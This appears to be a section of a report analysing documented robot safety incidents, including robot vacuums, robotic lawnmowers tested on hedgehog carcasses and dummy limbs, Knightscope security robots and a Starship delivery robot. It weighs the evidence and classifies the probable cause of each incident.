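Ecovacs' *Can Robot Vacuums Avoid Dog Poop And Pet Waste?* (2025) advertises "unlimited obstacle recognition" for the company's latest models but states twice that there is "no 100% guarantee" that a robot will avoid pet waste. Eufy is similarly inconsistent. It first claims that a robot will identify dog waste as something to avoid even if it hasn't been trained on images of it, then warns that most vacuums have no such training by default and that low, soft messes may not register as obstacles. The warnings are more believable than the claims because they don't help sell vacuums.

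### How misses add up over a year

A detector that is usually right can still fail often enough to matter if it has to be right many times. The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement of any product. Suppose a robot meets pet waste ten times a year and detects it 95% of the time. If each encounter is independent of the others, the chance that it detects all ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one smear is what remains:

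1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or about 40%.

The table gives the same calculation for other detection rates, and for a household where the robot meets waste only twice a year.

| Detection rate | Chance of a smear, ten encounters | Chance of a smear, two encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 19% |
| 95% | 40% | 10% |
| 99% | 10% | 2% |
| 99.5% | 5% | 1% |

House-training the dog helps about as much as a much better classifier. If the vacuum detects pet waste 95% of the time, cutting encounters from ten to two reduces the risk of at least one miss from 40% to 10%. With ten encounters, the detection rate would have to rise to about 99% for the same reduction.

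Assuming that misses are independent probably overstates the risk. Misses tend to cluster because the camera can repeatedly fail in the same dark corner or on the same patterned rug. If the average detection rate stays at 95% but the misses are concentrated in a few homes, fewer homes have any smear, and the affected homes have several.

iRobot's promise offers a rough check on the numbers. If 40% of buyers had a smear in the first year and all of them claimed, the company would have to give away two replacement robots for every five it sold. No manufacturer could afford that on a machine that sold for $849, so either the typical robot meets waste much less often than ten times a year, or it detects more than 95% of it, or many owners don't claim. The promise alone can't show which.

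A short test can't establish the detection rate either. Three runs past two piles of waste give six encounters, and a robot that detects waste only 80% of the time would still pass all six in about a quarter of such tests, since 0.8⁶ is about 0.26. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of reliable detection than it seems, though a single smear does show that the robot can miss waste.

### The sleeper in Changwon

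The South Korean incident happened in Changwon on 3 January 2015, according to TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015). Kotaku Australia placed it "earlier this month", perhaps because the story reached the foreign press in February. A 52-year-old woman was asleep on the floor of her home, as is common in South Korea, when pain woke her. A robot vacuum had drawn her hair into its nozzle.

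The robot ran for another minute or two, then stopped, still holding the hair. She could not free herself and called the emergency number. Cult of Mac reported that paramedics needed about half an hour to release her. The Register's *Robot vacuum cleaner EATS WOMAN* (2015) reported that the robot had pulled in 5 centimetres of hair and that the fire department took the machine apart. She lost about ten strands and was not seriously injured, according to WTOP (2015).

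Early reports got the brand wrong. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, first called the machine a Roomba, then added a correction after iRobot objected. iRobot said in a statement quoted by McGrath (2015), in *Disaster strikes when woman falls asleep on the floor*, that a Roomba switches off its cleaning system when it is not on the ground. This protects someone who picks the robot up, but it would not have helped in Changwon, where the robot was presumably on the floor the whole time.

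Paramedics believed that the robot had mistaken the woman's hair for debris. Like the idea that the chess robot mistook a finger for a pawn, this explanation assumes that the robot identifies objects. A basic vacuum draws in any light material that passes under its nozzle, without classifying it first. Its obstacle sensors would not have helped much, because long hair spreads across the floor well beyond the sleeper's head, and a robot can drive over it before its bumper touches anything solid.

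### Would a current vacuum recognise a person lying down?

A modern vacuum should avoid the sleeper's body, because a torso is as big as a piece of furniture and the robot will turn away when its lidar, camera or even bumper detects it. The robot can do this without recognising a person, but this doesn't protect her hair, which lies almost flat. To avoid the hair, the robot would have to recognise a person, or at least a head, and leave a wide margin around it, as the j7+ does with waste.

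There is little evidence that current vacuums do this. Ecovacs lists cables, socks, shoes and dog waste as examples of the household objects in its training images. Eufy advertises recognition of more than 200 objects, but its examples are also items such as socks and power cords. A company may well train its classifier on people without advertising it. However, the RTINGS.com course includes no person or hair, so a good score there doesn't show that a vacuum would avoid a sleeper. The closest substitute is the flat sock, which Lanctot included because it lies very low and a robot can suck it into the brush. A wig on the floor beside a dummy's head would be a cheap addition to the course.

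Manufacturers have put more effort into dealing with hair once it is in the brush. The Max 875 has a main brush that cuts hair to prevent tangles. A brush like that might have freed the woman in Changwon sooner by cutting her hair, but iRobot designed it for loose hair, and nobody appears to have tested it on hair attached to a person's head.

Owners can reduce the risk without relying on object recognition. Many apps let them draw no-go zones. Ecovacs suggests one around a dog's bed, and one around a sleeping mat would work equally well. In 2021, iRobot also introduced a setting that starts the vacuum when the owner's phone leaves the house. If the home is empty, the robot can't catch anyone's hair, but it can spread pet waste for the rest of its run because nobody is there to stop it at once, as Newton advises.

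### Classifying the two cases

The 2016 case is best described as a misspecified goal. The software directed the robot to cover the floor, as its designers intended, but that goal did not distinguish cleaning a mess from spreading it. The software had no category for waste, so this was not a misclassification. Nothing suggests a hardware or control fault either, and the warranty replacement is not evidence of one, since the robot was filthy.

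Poor sensing was part of the problem, and iRobot's engineers first tried to solve it with pressure and odour sensors. A better goal would have achieved nothing without a sensor that could detect waste, and the lack of one counts as a missing safeguard. But this was not a perception error, because the robot's existing sensors gave its software nothing to misread.

The same smear would be classified differently today if a j7+ caused it. The j7+ has a camera and a category for pet waste, so mistaking a photographed pile for bare floor would be a perception error, and more training images might prevent the next one. During a mapping run, however, recognition is inactive, and the j7+ is in much the same position as the Newtons' Roomba.

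Newton blamed his family for the mess, and scheduling a nightly run around a young puppy was arguably an operator's mistake. But it was an easy mistake to make, and iRobot knew that customers often made it. The cause is an inference from Newton's account. The spokesman's remark supports it only in general terms, because he was describing a common problem and had not examined this robot.

The main cause in the Changwon case was probably that the vacuum had no model of people, so it could pull in the woman's hair without misidentifying it. If the vacuum had a dirt sensor that steered it towards her hair, a perception error also contributed. The brush kept pulling for a minute or more after her hair was stuck. The vacuum lacked a motor that stopped and reversed under unusual load, which would have shortened the episode and perhaps let her pull loose.

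Cult of Mac wrote that the woman started the vacuum and then lay down, which would be a mistake, but The Register wrote that she had forgotten the robot was due to run, which would be a lapse. Either way, a manufacturer selling vacuums in South Korea could have expected people to rest on their floors.

The evidence here is weaker than in the Newtons' case. The paramedics arrived after the event and only presumed what had caused it. No manufacturer came forward to explain how the machine worked, and the rescuers had to dismantle it to get her out.

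## Robotic lawnmowers and what they fail to detect

A robotic lawnmower works much like a basic robot vacuum, except that it has spinning blades and often runs unattended in the dark. Most models detect an obstacle only by touching it. Few injuries to people have been documented, so the best evidence about what the machines detect comes from tests with imitation limbs and dead hedgehogs.

### How a mower senses boundaries and obstacles

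Many mowers stay on the lawn by detecting a boundary wire that the owner lays around the edge. Newer models use satellite navigation, cameras or lasers instead. Jungfer (2024) explains in *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"*, a summary of tests by Germany's main consumer organisation, that a camera mower can look for where the green stops. Two camera mowers in those tests had repeated trouble where the border around the lawn was too narrow.

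A wire or a satellite position tells the software nothing about what is lying on the grass. Mowers have other sensors for that, and each has its own blind spot:

| Sensor | What triggers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Collision sensor | An object pushes against the housing | A body too low or soft to push back |
| Wheel-motor current | The wheels meet resistance and the motors draw more current | A body light enough to push aside or roll over |
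| Lift or tilt sensor | The front of the mower rises | A body that fits underneath without raising it |
| Ultrasound | An echo comes back from an object ahead | Low objects and soft ones that return little sound |
| Camera | Software picks out an object in the picture | Anything the software does not recognise, especially in the dark |

The housing has to leave a gap above the ground so that grass can reach the blades, and a hand or a small animal can pass through the same gap. If the hand or animal then lifts the mower, the blades must stop, but stopping can take a second or more. Husqvarna's mowers have top speeds of about 35 to 65 centimetres per second, so the blades can reach a small body before they stop. A sleeping person or an animal that freezes doesn't move out of the way in that time.

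### Injuries to people

Medical journals appear to contain no case report of a robotic mower injuring a person. The closest evidence concerns lawnmowers in general. Koskimäki and Sinikumpu (2026), in *Lawnmowers cause children serious injuries of the extremities requiring surgical treatment*, reviewed the cases of children under 13 who needed surgery for such injuries at Oulu University Hospital in Finland between 2009 and 2023. There were ten cases, and ride-on mowers caused eight of them. None of the children had been operating the mower.

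Ten cases from one hospital don't show that robotic mowers are harmless. They are too few to estimate the risk from any one type of mower, and doctors rarely write up a cut finger that needs only a few stitches.

In 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris, working from Germany, took control of a Yarbo mower in the United States and nearly drove it over an editor of The Verge, according to OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026). The widely reported near miss was a demonstration of how poorly the manufacturer had secured its machines, not a failure of detection. Even so, a mower that always stopped for people, whatever command it received, would have been safer.

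### Tests with imitation hands and feet

Stiftung Warentest, a consumer organisation, has tested mowers with artificial limbs for years. In 2018 all eight mowers it tested stopped for a simulated standing child, but two drove over the dummy feet of a crawling one, according to a dpa report in The Star (2018). Fraunhofer's *Robotic lawn mowers* reports that no mower stopped for a replica of a child's hand, probably in the same test. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, was promoting its own laser sensor as the solution.

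The 2022 results were better for feet but not for arms. *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»* (Jungfer, 2022) reports that no model injured the dummy child's foot, but every model except the Einhell Freelexo cut the arm, a wooden rod 4 centimetres thick and 55 centimetres long.

If the mowers detect obstacles by touch, that would explain the difference. A foot is tall enough to block or lift the housing, but a thin rod on the ground can slip under it. A real arm is softer than wood, so it might trigger the sensors even less reliably, although a child who felt the mower might pull away.

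Official requirements don't close this gap. In 2024, seven of eight mowers met the European safety standard for children's feet, but Stiftung Warentest applied stricter criteria and marked all eight down. Mowers without a boundary wire can also be unsafe. Digitec's *Robot mower tested* (2025) summarises another German magazine's 2025 test of eight such models, one of which failed because of safety problems.

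### What happened to the hedgehogs

Tests with dead hedgehogs are a good way to measure what a mower's sensors detect, because researchers can repeat them hundreds of times. This report does not count injuries to hedgehogs as robot incidents, because hedgehogs are neither people nor property.

Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 models on carcasses of four sizes, from dependent young under 200 grams to large adults of about a kilogram. They usually placed the carcass three metres in front of the mower, either upright and facing it or on its side with its back or stomach towards it. Each model underwent 12 tests, for a total of 216.

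Every model, including those with ultrasound or a camera, had to touch a hedgehog carcass before reacting. None detected the dependent young, the smallest animals tested. In 36 of the 54 tests with them, the mower drove over the carcass without visibly injuring it because the blades passed above it. The team had set the blades to their maximum height to protect the test lawn, so a normal setting might have done more harm.

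Of the other 180 tests, 45 ended in injuries, which ranged from small punctures to disembowelment. Eleven of the 18 models caused at least one injury. Gardena's Sileno Life did no damage in its ten scored tests, whereas Honda's Miimo HRM 3000 injured the carcass in eight of nine.

Blade type seemed to affect how often the mowers caused injuries. Fixed blades caused injuries in 27 of 50 tests, while pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass, did so in 18 of 130. Pivoting blades can make a collision less harmful even if the mower fails to detect the animal.

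A second round of experiments, however, found no clear effect of any technical feature. *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) tested 19 models on hedgehog carcasses of 250 to 600 grams in six positions. Its analysis allowed for differences between models, whereas the 2021 analysis had treated every collision as independent, although each model contributed about ten. Only two of the 19 mowers had fixed blades, so the 2023 tests provide little evidence about blade type.

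Again, the mowers generally reacted to a carcass only after touching it. One turned away without contact, but drove over the carcass when the team repeated the test. The researchers suspect that it had first detected something larger in the background, perhaps their camera. Four models caused few or no injuries. The other 15 injured carcasses often enough across both rounds for the team to estimate a risk for each model.

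A hedgehog's height predicted injury better than its weight did. The risk rose with height up to about 7 centimetres and then fell, which fits the way the sensors work. The blades can pass over a very low body, and a tall one blocks the housing, but one of medium height gets under the housing and within reach of the blades.

These experiments measure the effects of a collision but not how often collisions occur. In *Facing Danger*, a related study with live hedgehogs and a disarmed mower, the animals tended either to run away or to stay upright. A hedgehog can run 50 metres a minute, faster than Husqvarna's mowers. Another reservation is that the team tested 17 of the 19 second-round models at Husqvarna's headquarters. The team had invited other manufacturers too, but only Husqvarna and Stihl supplied mowers.

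### Counting cuts in Germany

The number of live hedgehogs that mowers injure is harder to establish. *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (Berger, 2023) covers 370 cases of hedgehogs with cuts, reported by 71 contributors over 16 months. At least 175 of the hedgehogs (47%) died or were hurt so badly that they were put down. Excluding the 75 whose fate was unknown, the share was 59%.

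The collection has serious limits. Berger, of the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research in Berlin, used a Facebook group to recruit people to report cases, and many of the larger rescue centres did not take part. The increase in cases from 2022 to 2023 may partly reflect the group becoming better known. Most importantly, the photographs show the wounds but not what caused them, and string trimmers also cut hedgehogs.

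Berger compared injuries across the days of the week. German noise rules ban the use of other garden machines on Sundays, so an excess of fresh cuts on that day would point to robotic mowers. Berger found no significant difference between days, but argues that the absence of a Sunday dip still suggests that robotic mowers caused many of the injuries. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because only 121 of the animals were found within 12 hours of being hurt.

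Other publications have treated the 370 cases less carefully. SmartHome Kompass' *47 % der verletzten Igel sterben* attributes all of them to robotic mowers. *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a motion by Green members of the German parliament, also uses them as evidence against the machines. It says that hedgehogs curl up instead of fleeing, which the tests with live animals contradict.

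### Dummies, night bans and the makers' replies

Rasmussen and her colleagues want a standard crash test as part of Europe's safety rules for mowers. The test would use two dummies, one 7 centimetres tall and the other at least 10. The mower would drive at each dummy 60 times, 20 in each of three positions. A model would fail if it caused a single injury, and one that drove over a dummy even once without injuring it could not carry a "safe for hedgehogs" label.

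This test's 120 trials would make it much stricter than six encounters between a vacuum and fake pet waste. A mower that injured one dummy in 20 would have only about a 0.2% chance of finishing without an injury. A mower that injured one in 100 would still have about a 30% chance (0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30). The dummies also don't represent young hedgehogs under 200 grams, which no mower detected in 2021.

Many German authorities have acted without waiting for a test. Cologne, Leipzig, Mainz, Göttingen and Munich restricted night mowing, according to Ebner and colleagues, and in November 2025 eight federal states asked for a nationwide rule. ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026) reported that the district of Kassel introduced a ban in July 2026, and ntv described similar measures elsewhere in Hesse that August. There was still no national ban that summer, and the Ortenau district was considering a local one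 while hoping for a federal solution, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Igel gegen Mähroboter*.

Opinions differ on how far to restrict robotic mowing. Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government of the Swiss canton of Bern rejected a night ban in favour of public information and more natural gardens, but that the cantonal parliament will make the final decision. PUBLICUS's legal article *Das Aus für Rasenmähroboter* (2026) argues that German wildlife law already forbids robotic mowing at any hour.

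Ebner and colleagues point out that municipalities can't check whether owners obey a ban. Their motion proposes requiring manufacturers to block night mowing in the software of new machines from 2027. Daylight mowing avoids the hours when a nocturnal animal is most active, but children are more likely to be playing on the lawn then, so owners who change the schedule have more reason to supervise the mower.

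Manufacturers have responded mainly by changing their products. Some now ship mowers with hedgehog-friendly default settings, and Husqvarna offers a routine that parks the machine overnight. Stihl points to technical improvements in its newer models, and the experiments partly support this. Its iMOW 422PC injured the carcass in eight of ten scored tests in the first round, while the newer iMOW 7 was among the four models that caused few or no injuries in the second. DIY stores have also begun to warn customers, according to ntv's *Mähroboter verletzen Igel* (2026).

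### Cameras and heat sensors

The 2023 experiments included no mowers with cameras, so they can't show how well current models work. Ebner and colleagues report that a German test of five models in 2025 found that they did not reliably avoid hedgehogs. The motion also mentions more recent tests in which new models did much better, especially those that combine cameras with laser sensors, but it gives no detection rates, so it is unclear how often these mowers still miss a hedgehog.

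Thermal imaging is also promising, because a warm body stands out against cool grass even when it is low and still. The contrast is presumably weaker on a sunny afternoon, when the lawn is warm too. Eufy showed a mower with thermal imaging at the IFA trade fair in Berlin in September 2026, according to SmartHome Kompass, and TechRadar's *This new robot lawn mower comes with its own infrared hedgehog-spotter* describes a similar feature. Independent testers don't appear to have published results for either.

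### A missing signal or a misread one

If a mower that relies on touch cuts a child's arm, the main cause is usually that it has no model of people. None of its sensors respond to the arm, just as none of the sensors on the Newtons' Roomba responded to pet waste, so better software alone would not help. The mower needs a sensor that responds to the arm or a guard that keeps the arm away from the blades.

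If the lift sensor registers a slight rise but the software classifies it as uneven ground, the cause is a perception error. A lower threshold might then prevent the injury, but the mower would stop unnecessarily more often. An observer cannot distinguish this error from a sensor that registered nothing, because the mower drives on in both cases. Rasmussen and colleagues could not measure how sensitive the lift sensors were, so they could not tell from their tests which failure had occurred.

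It is easier to tell whether the sensor is at fault when the robot uses a camera, as the Roomba j7+ does. If the lawn is too dark for a hedgehog to appear in the picture, the choice of sensor is at fault, and the owner can avoid the problem by mowing in daylight.

The evidence on detection is strong because independent testers staged the collisions and filmed many of them. But for most of the wounded hedgehogs in Berger's collection, nobody knows which machine caused the injury or what its sensors registered.

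## A security robot and a toddler in a Californian shopping centre (2016)

On the afternoon of 7 July 2016, a security robot and a 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. The boy had a scrape and some swelling. His parents said that the robot knocked him down and drove over his foot, while its manufacturer, Knightscope, said that he ran into it. The robot had a way of detecting a child before contact, unlike a mower that reacts only to touch, so a simple lack of sensors is unlikely to explain the collision.

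The robot was a K5, which patrols on its own, streams video and alerts guards to anything unusual. It stood 5 feet (1.5 metres) tall and weighed 300 pounds (136 kilograms), roughly 13 times as much as a boy of that age. Knightscope (2016) gave its typical speed as about 1 mile per hour (0.45 metres per second) and said that its nearly 30 sensors, including laser range finders and sonar, covered distances from less than an inch to over 300 feet. *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) also lists radar, a thermal camera and a microphone. A bump at that speed is fairly mild, but a robot this heavy could do a small child more harm if he fell and it rolled over him.

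### Two accounts of a few seconds

The boy was several steps ahead of his parents when the K5 approached, according to CNN's *300-pound mall robot runs over toddler* (2016). His mother, Tiffany Teng, said that it drove straight into him, hit his head and knocked him down, then ran over his right foot. She pushed with all her strength but could not stop it, and her husband pulled the boy out from under it. The Mercury News' *Stanford Shopping Center* (2016) reports that an ambulance crew confirmed he was all right but advised the family to see a doctor. X-rays showed no fracture.

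Knightscope published its own report six days after the collision. In this version the boy left his parents and ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then "ran backwards directly into the front quarter" of the robot, which stopped as he fell. It resumed its patrol once his parents had picked him up.

Teng replied that her son could not run backwards. The company gave a more plausible description of the robot's video in KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*. It said that the robot veers away and stops, and the boy looks back at his parents and then runs into it. Toddlers often run one way while looking another. But in this account the robot stops before the collision, not at the moment of contact as in the written report.

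| | The parents | Knightscope |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | The robot drove into the boy and hit his head | The boy ran into the robot |
| The robot's next movement | It rolled on, over his right foot | None, because it had stopped |
| Likely cause, if true | The software missed the boy, or the robot failed to stop for him | The robot steered around the boy, and he changed direction |

The two sides may disagree less about the first contact than the table suggests. KTVU also reports that Teng saw her son bump into the robot before it ran over his foot. The main dispute would then be whether the robot kept moving afterwards.

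The injuries are inconclusive. The boy's swollen foot fits the parents' account better, since a child who runs into a blunt object and falls is more likely to bruise his face or knees. But he had no fracture, which is slight evidence against a wheel having put its full load on the foot, although the wheel may have caught only the edge.

### What the robot's records could show

Knightscope based its case partly on the fact that the robot registered no vibration alert and its motors did not fault, which the company said would happen if they met an obstacle. This evidence is weak because both sides agree that the boy and the robot collided, so the vibration alarm missed at least one real collision and could also have missed the boy's foot. A toddler's foot might not strain the motors of such a heavy machine enough to cause a fault either. An adult pushing hard should be easier to register, so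 perhaps the robot had already stopped when Teng pushed it, or the motors needed even more resistance to fault.

Knightscope evidently meant the passage about the alarms as a denial that the robot had run over anything, but The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) took it as an admission that the sensors had not registered an obstacle correctly.

A log of wheel speed, synchronised with the video, would probably settle the matter. Early K5s had their two powered wheels at the sides of the body, according to Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025), a trade magazine. If the 2016 robot had this layout, those wheels were roughly half a metre behind its front edge. The robot would have had to keep rolling for about a second before one of them reached the foot of a boy lying in front of it, or somewhat less if a smaller front wheel reached him first.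 The log would clearly show that movement. The obstacle data from the same moments would show whether the software detected the boy and whether it lost track of him at close range.

Nobody independent of Knightscope and the mall appears to have examined these data. KTVU attributed its description of the video to the company. Teng objected that the robot's cameras might not have captured everything from their angles. The mall docked its K5s and said it was investigating thoroughly. The mall may well have had the recordings, because Knightscope's *Preliminary Offering Circular* (2016), a document for investors, says that clients can recall and save what their robots record, but it doesn't seem to have published any findings. Knightscope invited the family to its headquarters to learn about the technology but did not mention showing them the video. By late July the company had stopped giving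 interviews, which it said was at Teng's request.

Teng also said a guard had told her that a robot hit another child in the same week. Knightscope had received no such report, and the mall declined to comment. The claim is hearsay, but it bears on the company's safety record of 25,000 miles without "any reported incidents", which would not include collisions that nobody reported to Knightscope.

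### Predicting where a toddler will go

A robot that moves among people has to plan for where they will be, as well as where they are. The simplest way is to locate a person in successive scans, work out a velocity from the change in position, and assume that the velocity stays the same:

predicted position = current position + velocity × time ahead

This works reasonably well for an adult crossing a hall, who usually walks straight towards a destination for the next second or two. A toddler may run towards something interesting, look round for a parent and turn back, all within a few seconds. If a child moving at speed *v* turns round just after the last scan, after a time *t* he is 2*vt* away from his predicted position. At 1 metre per second, after half a second the prediction is wrong by 1 metre, which is more than the width of the robot.

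Averaging over more scans makes the estimated velocity steadier, but the software takes longer to detect a turn. It can also track several possible paths and assign each a probability. This helps only if the planner accounts for the unlikely paths, because the about-turn, though unlikely, is the path that ends in a collision.

A more cautious method assumes that the child could move in any direction, and so could be anywhere within a circle of radius *vt*, which grows as the prediction extends further ahead. The robot must be outside the circle or standing still by the time the edge reaches it. Speed and separation monitoring, which the Moscow chess robot lacked, works on the same principle.

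The K5's looks may make it harder to predict how children will move around it. Durham's 2016 profile of the company, *New "K"night Watchman*, called the robot's rounded figure "cute" enough not to scare babies, and Teng compared it to R2-D2, the friendly robot in *Star Wars*. Children will tend to run towards a robot they find attractive, whereas people seldom run towards equipment such as a cleaning trolley.

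### Stopping compared with steering around

A short calculation shows why stopping can be safer. It uses the speed and width of the 2016 K5 and assumes that a child runs straight at the robot at 1 metre per second. It also assumes that the robot takes half a second to react, then brakes at 1 metre per second squared.

1. While reacting, the robot rolls forward 0.22 metres.
2. While braking, it rolls another 0.10 metres and comes to rest 0.95 seconds after the start.
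3. In those 0.95 seconds the child covers 0.95 metres.

The robot is therefore motionless before contact if the gap was at least 0.22 + 0.10 + 0.95 ≈ 1.3 metres.

Steering around him takes more room. The K5 was 0.9 metres wide and a toddler is about 0.3, so if the child is heading for its middle, the robot has to move 0.6 metres sideways. Even if it could slide directly sideways at full speed, it would need about 1.3 seconds after its half-second reaction, and the gap would have to be about 2.1 metres. The child must also keep running straight. If he turns to the same side as the robot, he can cover the same 0.6 metres in 0.6 seconds and run into it while it is still moving.

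A child can still run into a robot that has stopped, but it can't roll onto his foot. However, a robot that stopped for everyone within 1.3 metres would hardly move in a crowded shopping centre. Stopping is also the wrong response if a wheel is already on someone's foot. The robot would then need to detect the contact and back off, much as a gripper should let go of a finger.

Speed greatly affects both stopping distance and the energy of a collision. Knightscope lists the current K5 at 420 pounds (190 kilograms) and up to 3 miles per hour. Under the same assumptions, the robot needs a gap of 3.4 metres to stop from that speed, and it carries almost 13 times as much energy into a collision as the 2016 model did at its usual pace.

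### The probable cause in Palo Alto

If Knightscope's account is right, the likely cause is that the robot misread the situation. It detected the boy and steered away from him, but he did not go where its plan required. Delivery robots, which have knocked people over on pavements, face the same difficulty.

This classification assumes that the software predicted the boy's movement, or at least treated him as a person. Knightscope told investors that its robots could detect people, but listed this as a security function, alongside detecting number plates and heat. Uncrewed Systems Technology describes a newer K5 as detecting obstacles and navigating around them, much as a self-driving car does. If the 2016 robot's navigation software treated the boy only as an obstacle, "no model of people" would be the better label.

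The parents' account suggests that either the software failed to detect a boy directly in front of the robot or a hardware or control fault kept the robot from stopping. CNN wrote that the toddler's small size "appeared to confuse" the robot, but cited no evidence.

Whichever account is correct, the K5 probably lacked a safeguard. Even a cheap robot vacuum has a bumper that reacts to touch, but the K5's vibration and motor alarms both failed to register a collision with a child. The robot may have had other contact sensors that Knightscope didn't mention, but the company had good reason to mention them.

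Judging by the operator's own statement, a misreading of the situation best explains the first contact. It is not known whether the robot then ran over the boy's foot. Four months later, Knightscope warned investors that it had "limited experience in operating our machines in crowded environments" and that collisions might follow.

### The K5 in the fountain

On 17 July 2017, another K5, nicknamed Steve, left its patrol zone at a development in Washington, D.C., and drove into a fountain. Nobody was hurt, and the main damage was to the robot.

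Knightscope investigated using the robot's partly damaged "black box", video footage and several days of tests at the site. It ruled out rain and foul play. The cause was a wheel skid on loose brick, which the robot's software for detecting wheel slip did not register. The company said this prevented the system for identifying drops from working.

A robot of this kind estimates how far it has moved partly by counting the turns of its wheels. If a wheel skids without turning, the robot moves further than the count indicates, and its software stores a false position unless another sensor corrects the error. Knightscope didn't explain how skidding defeated the robot's drop detection. The robot may have been nearer the edge than its software calculated, or it may have detected the edge and braked but slid on over the brick.

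The first possibility is a perception error, and the second is closer to a control fault. Knightscope emphasised undetected skidding, which suggests a perception error. A raised kerb around the water would have prevented the fall in either case.

This statement also comes from the operator, but it is more credible than the 2016 report because Knightscope named a defect in its own software, described how it had found the defect and announced changes to fix it. In 2016 it named no defect and called the collision a "freakish accident".

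The company also argued that it had to develop such robots in real environments because laboratory development was not commercially reasonable. No laboratory contains every kind of paving, but engineers could have tested the robot on this brick, as they later did, before it patrolled beside open water. According to Uncrewed Systems Technology, Knightscope now surveys each site in person, and installation and debugging can take three to five days each.

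### The robot on the escalator in Fuzhou

On 25 December 2020, a robot that guided shoppers around a mall in Fuzhou, China, went onto an escalator, fell and knocked over people riding it. The mall's manager said that two customers were hit and neither was seriously hurt. He also said that the robot had moved to the escalator without anyone steering it, and that the robot company would take it apart to find the cause. The mall had stopped using it by 27 December.

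No explanation appears to have followed. The AI Incident Database's *Robot in Chinese Shopping Mall Fell off the Escalator, Knocking down Passengers* lists the developer as unknown and notes that it is unclear whether the robot used AI.

Several causes are possible. A sensor for detecting drops may have failed. The software may have stored a false position, as it perhaps did in Washington, and treated the escalator as open floor. Or the sensor may have worked but detected no drop, because the first steps of a descending escalator are level with the floor. By the time the steps separated, the escalator would already have been carrying the robot down.

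The cause of the Fuzhou incident is therefore "not known". A software error in tracking the shoppers is unlikely, since the falling robot would have hit them however well it tracked people. Bollards at the top of the escalator, like those used to keep trolleys off, would have stopped the robot whether a sensor had failed or its map was wrong.

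## Delivery robots that struck or obstructed people on pavements

Delivery robots carry food and parcels along pavements, where, like the K5, they must steer among people who may suddenly change direction. Most are low boxes on four or six wheels that drive themselves at about walking pace and call on a remote operator for help. The worst documented injuries came from falls. In Arizona a robot backed into a parking attendant, and in New Jersey a cyclist went over his handlebars when a robot entered his lane. Other robots have done harm by stopping or standing in the way, although designers generally treat stopping as the safe response.

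### The robot that reversed at Arizona State University

On the morning of 22 September 2023, a six-wheeled robot belonging to Starship Technologies knocked over Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant, outside a garage at Arizona State University in Tempe. The responding officer, Van Buhler (2023), in *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident*, and a police analyst, Jeffrey Nix, each described security footage of the incident from two angles. Together, their accounts give this sequence:

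1. The robot was heading west past the garage entrance. It moved about four feet (1.2 metres), stopped and reversed to where it had started. Van Buhler noted a vehicle trying to enter the garage at that point.
2. A pedestrian walked past in front of the robot, which stayed still.
3. The robot set off west again as Perez walked behind it. It then abruptly reversed, hit her and kept reversing as she fell.
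4. It drove forward several feet and reversed towards her again while she lay on the ground, but stopped before it reached her.

The robot then left in stops and starts, and a car entering the garage almost hit it. Perez had pain in her lower back, a cut about 4 inches (10 centimetres) long near her left elbow, and trouble walking. Her lawyers later said she had fractured her spine.

Some news reports, including Carey's *Can You Believe It?* (2026), say the robot hit Perez twice. The headline of Cortright's *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (2026) describes it as "repeatedly striking" her. Nix's description of the footage contradicts these reports, and Perez told the officer only that the robot had tried to back into her again.

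A man from Starship asked the police for Perez's details so that he could offer her the company's insurance information and "promo codes" for discounts on its deliveries. 404 Media obtained the police report a year later and reported the offer in *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* (2024). A Starship spokesperson told the site that the robot had touched a pedestrian "at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle".

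Van Buhler had written that no vehicle was trying to enter the garage when the robot reversed into Perez, and that nothing else appeared to be in front of the robot. When 404 Media asked about this, the spokesperson declined to give details and said that Starship's insurer was handling the matter.

Both statements can be true if the robot's sensors detected a car outside the security cameras' view. Otherwise, the software may have mistaken something else for a car, or kept a record of the car that had made the robot back up earlier. A remote operator could also have driven the robot backwards.

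Backing away from a car is sensible only if the way back is clear. If the robot's software didn't check behind it before reversing, its designers gave it a goal that didn't account for pedestrians there. If it did check, it missed a woman almost directly behind it. The last reversal stopped short of Perez. A sensor may have detected her on the ground, or the robot may have finished backing up anyway.

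### The lawsuit and the missing footage

Perez has sued Starship in Maricopa County Superior Court for negligence and strict product liability. Under the second claim, the company would be liable for a defective product even if it had been careful. Her lawyers argue that the software and sensors were dangerously defective and that Starship used the campus as a testing ground, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). Starship blames her negligence, pre-existing injuries and a third party, Carey reports. The case was still open in late July 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling or settlement since. Starship has withdrawn from many American campuses, and its rival Avride was taking over 21 of them that autumn, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026).

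The robot's recordings could show why it reversed. Starship told the police that footage would be available about 24 hours after its robots returned to their dock. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) and Carey both report that the company handed it over. But the police report as released describes only the security cameras, and Van Buhler wrote that he would add a supplement when Starship's footage arrived.

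Starship also records how its robots move. After two students took one into their dormitory, the company told police it had no video because the robot was idle, but had evidence of "vertical movement", which matched a ride in the lift. If Starship kept similar data from September 2023, they should show when the robot reversed and how fast. A log of commands would show whether the software or a person made it reverse.

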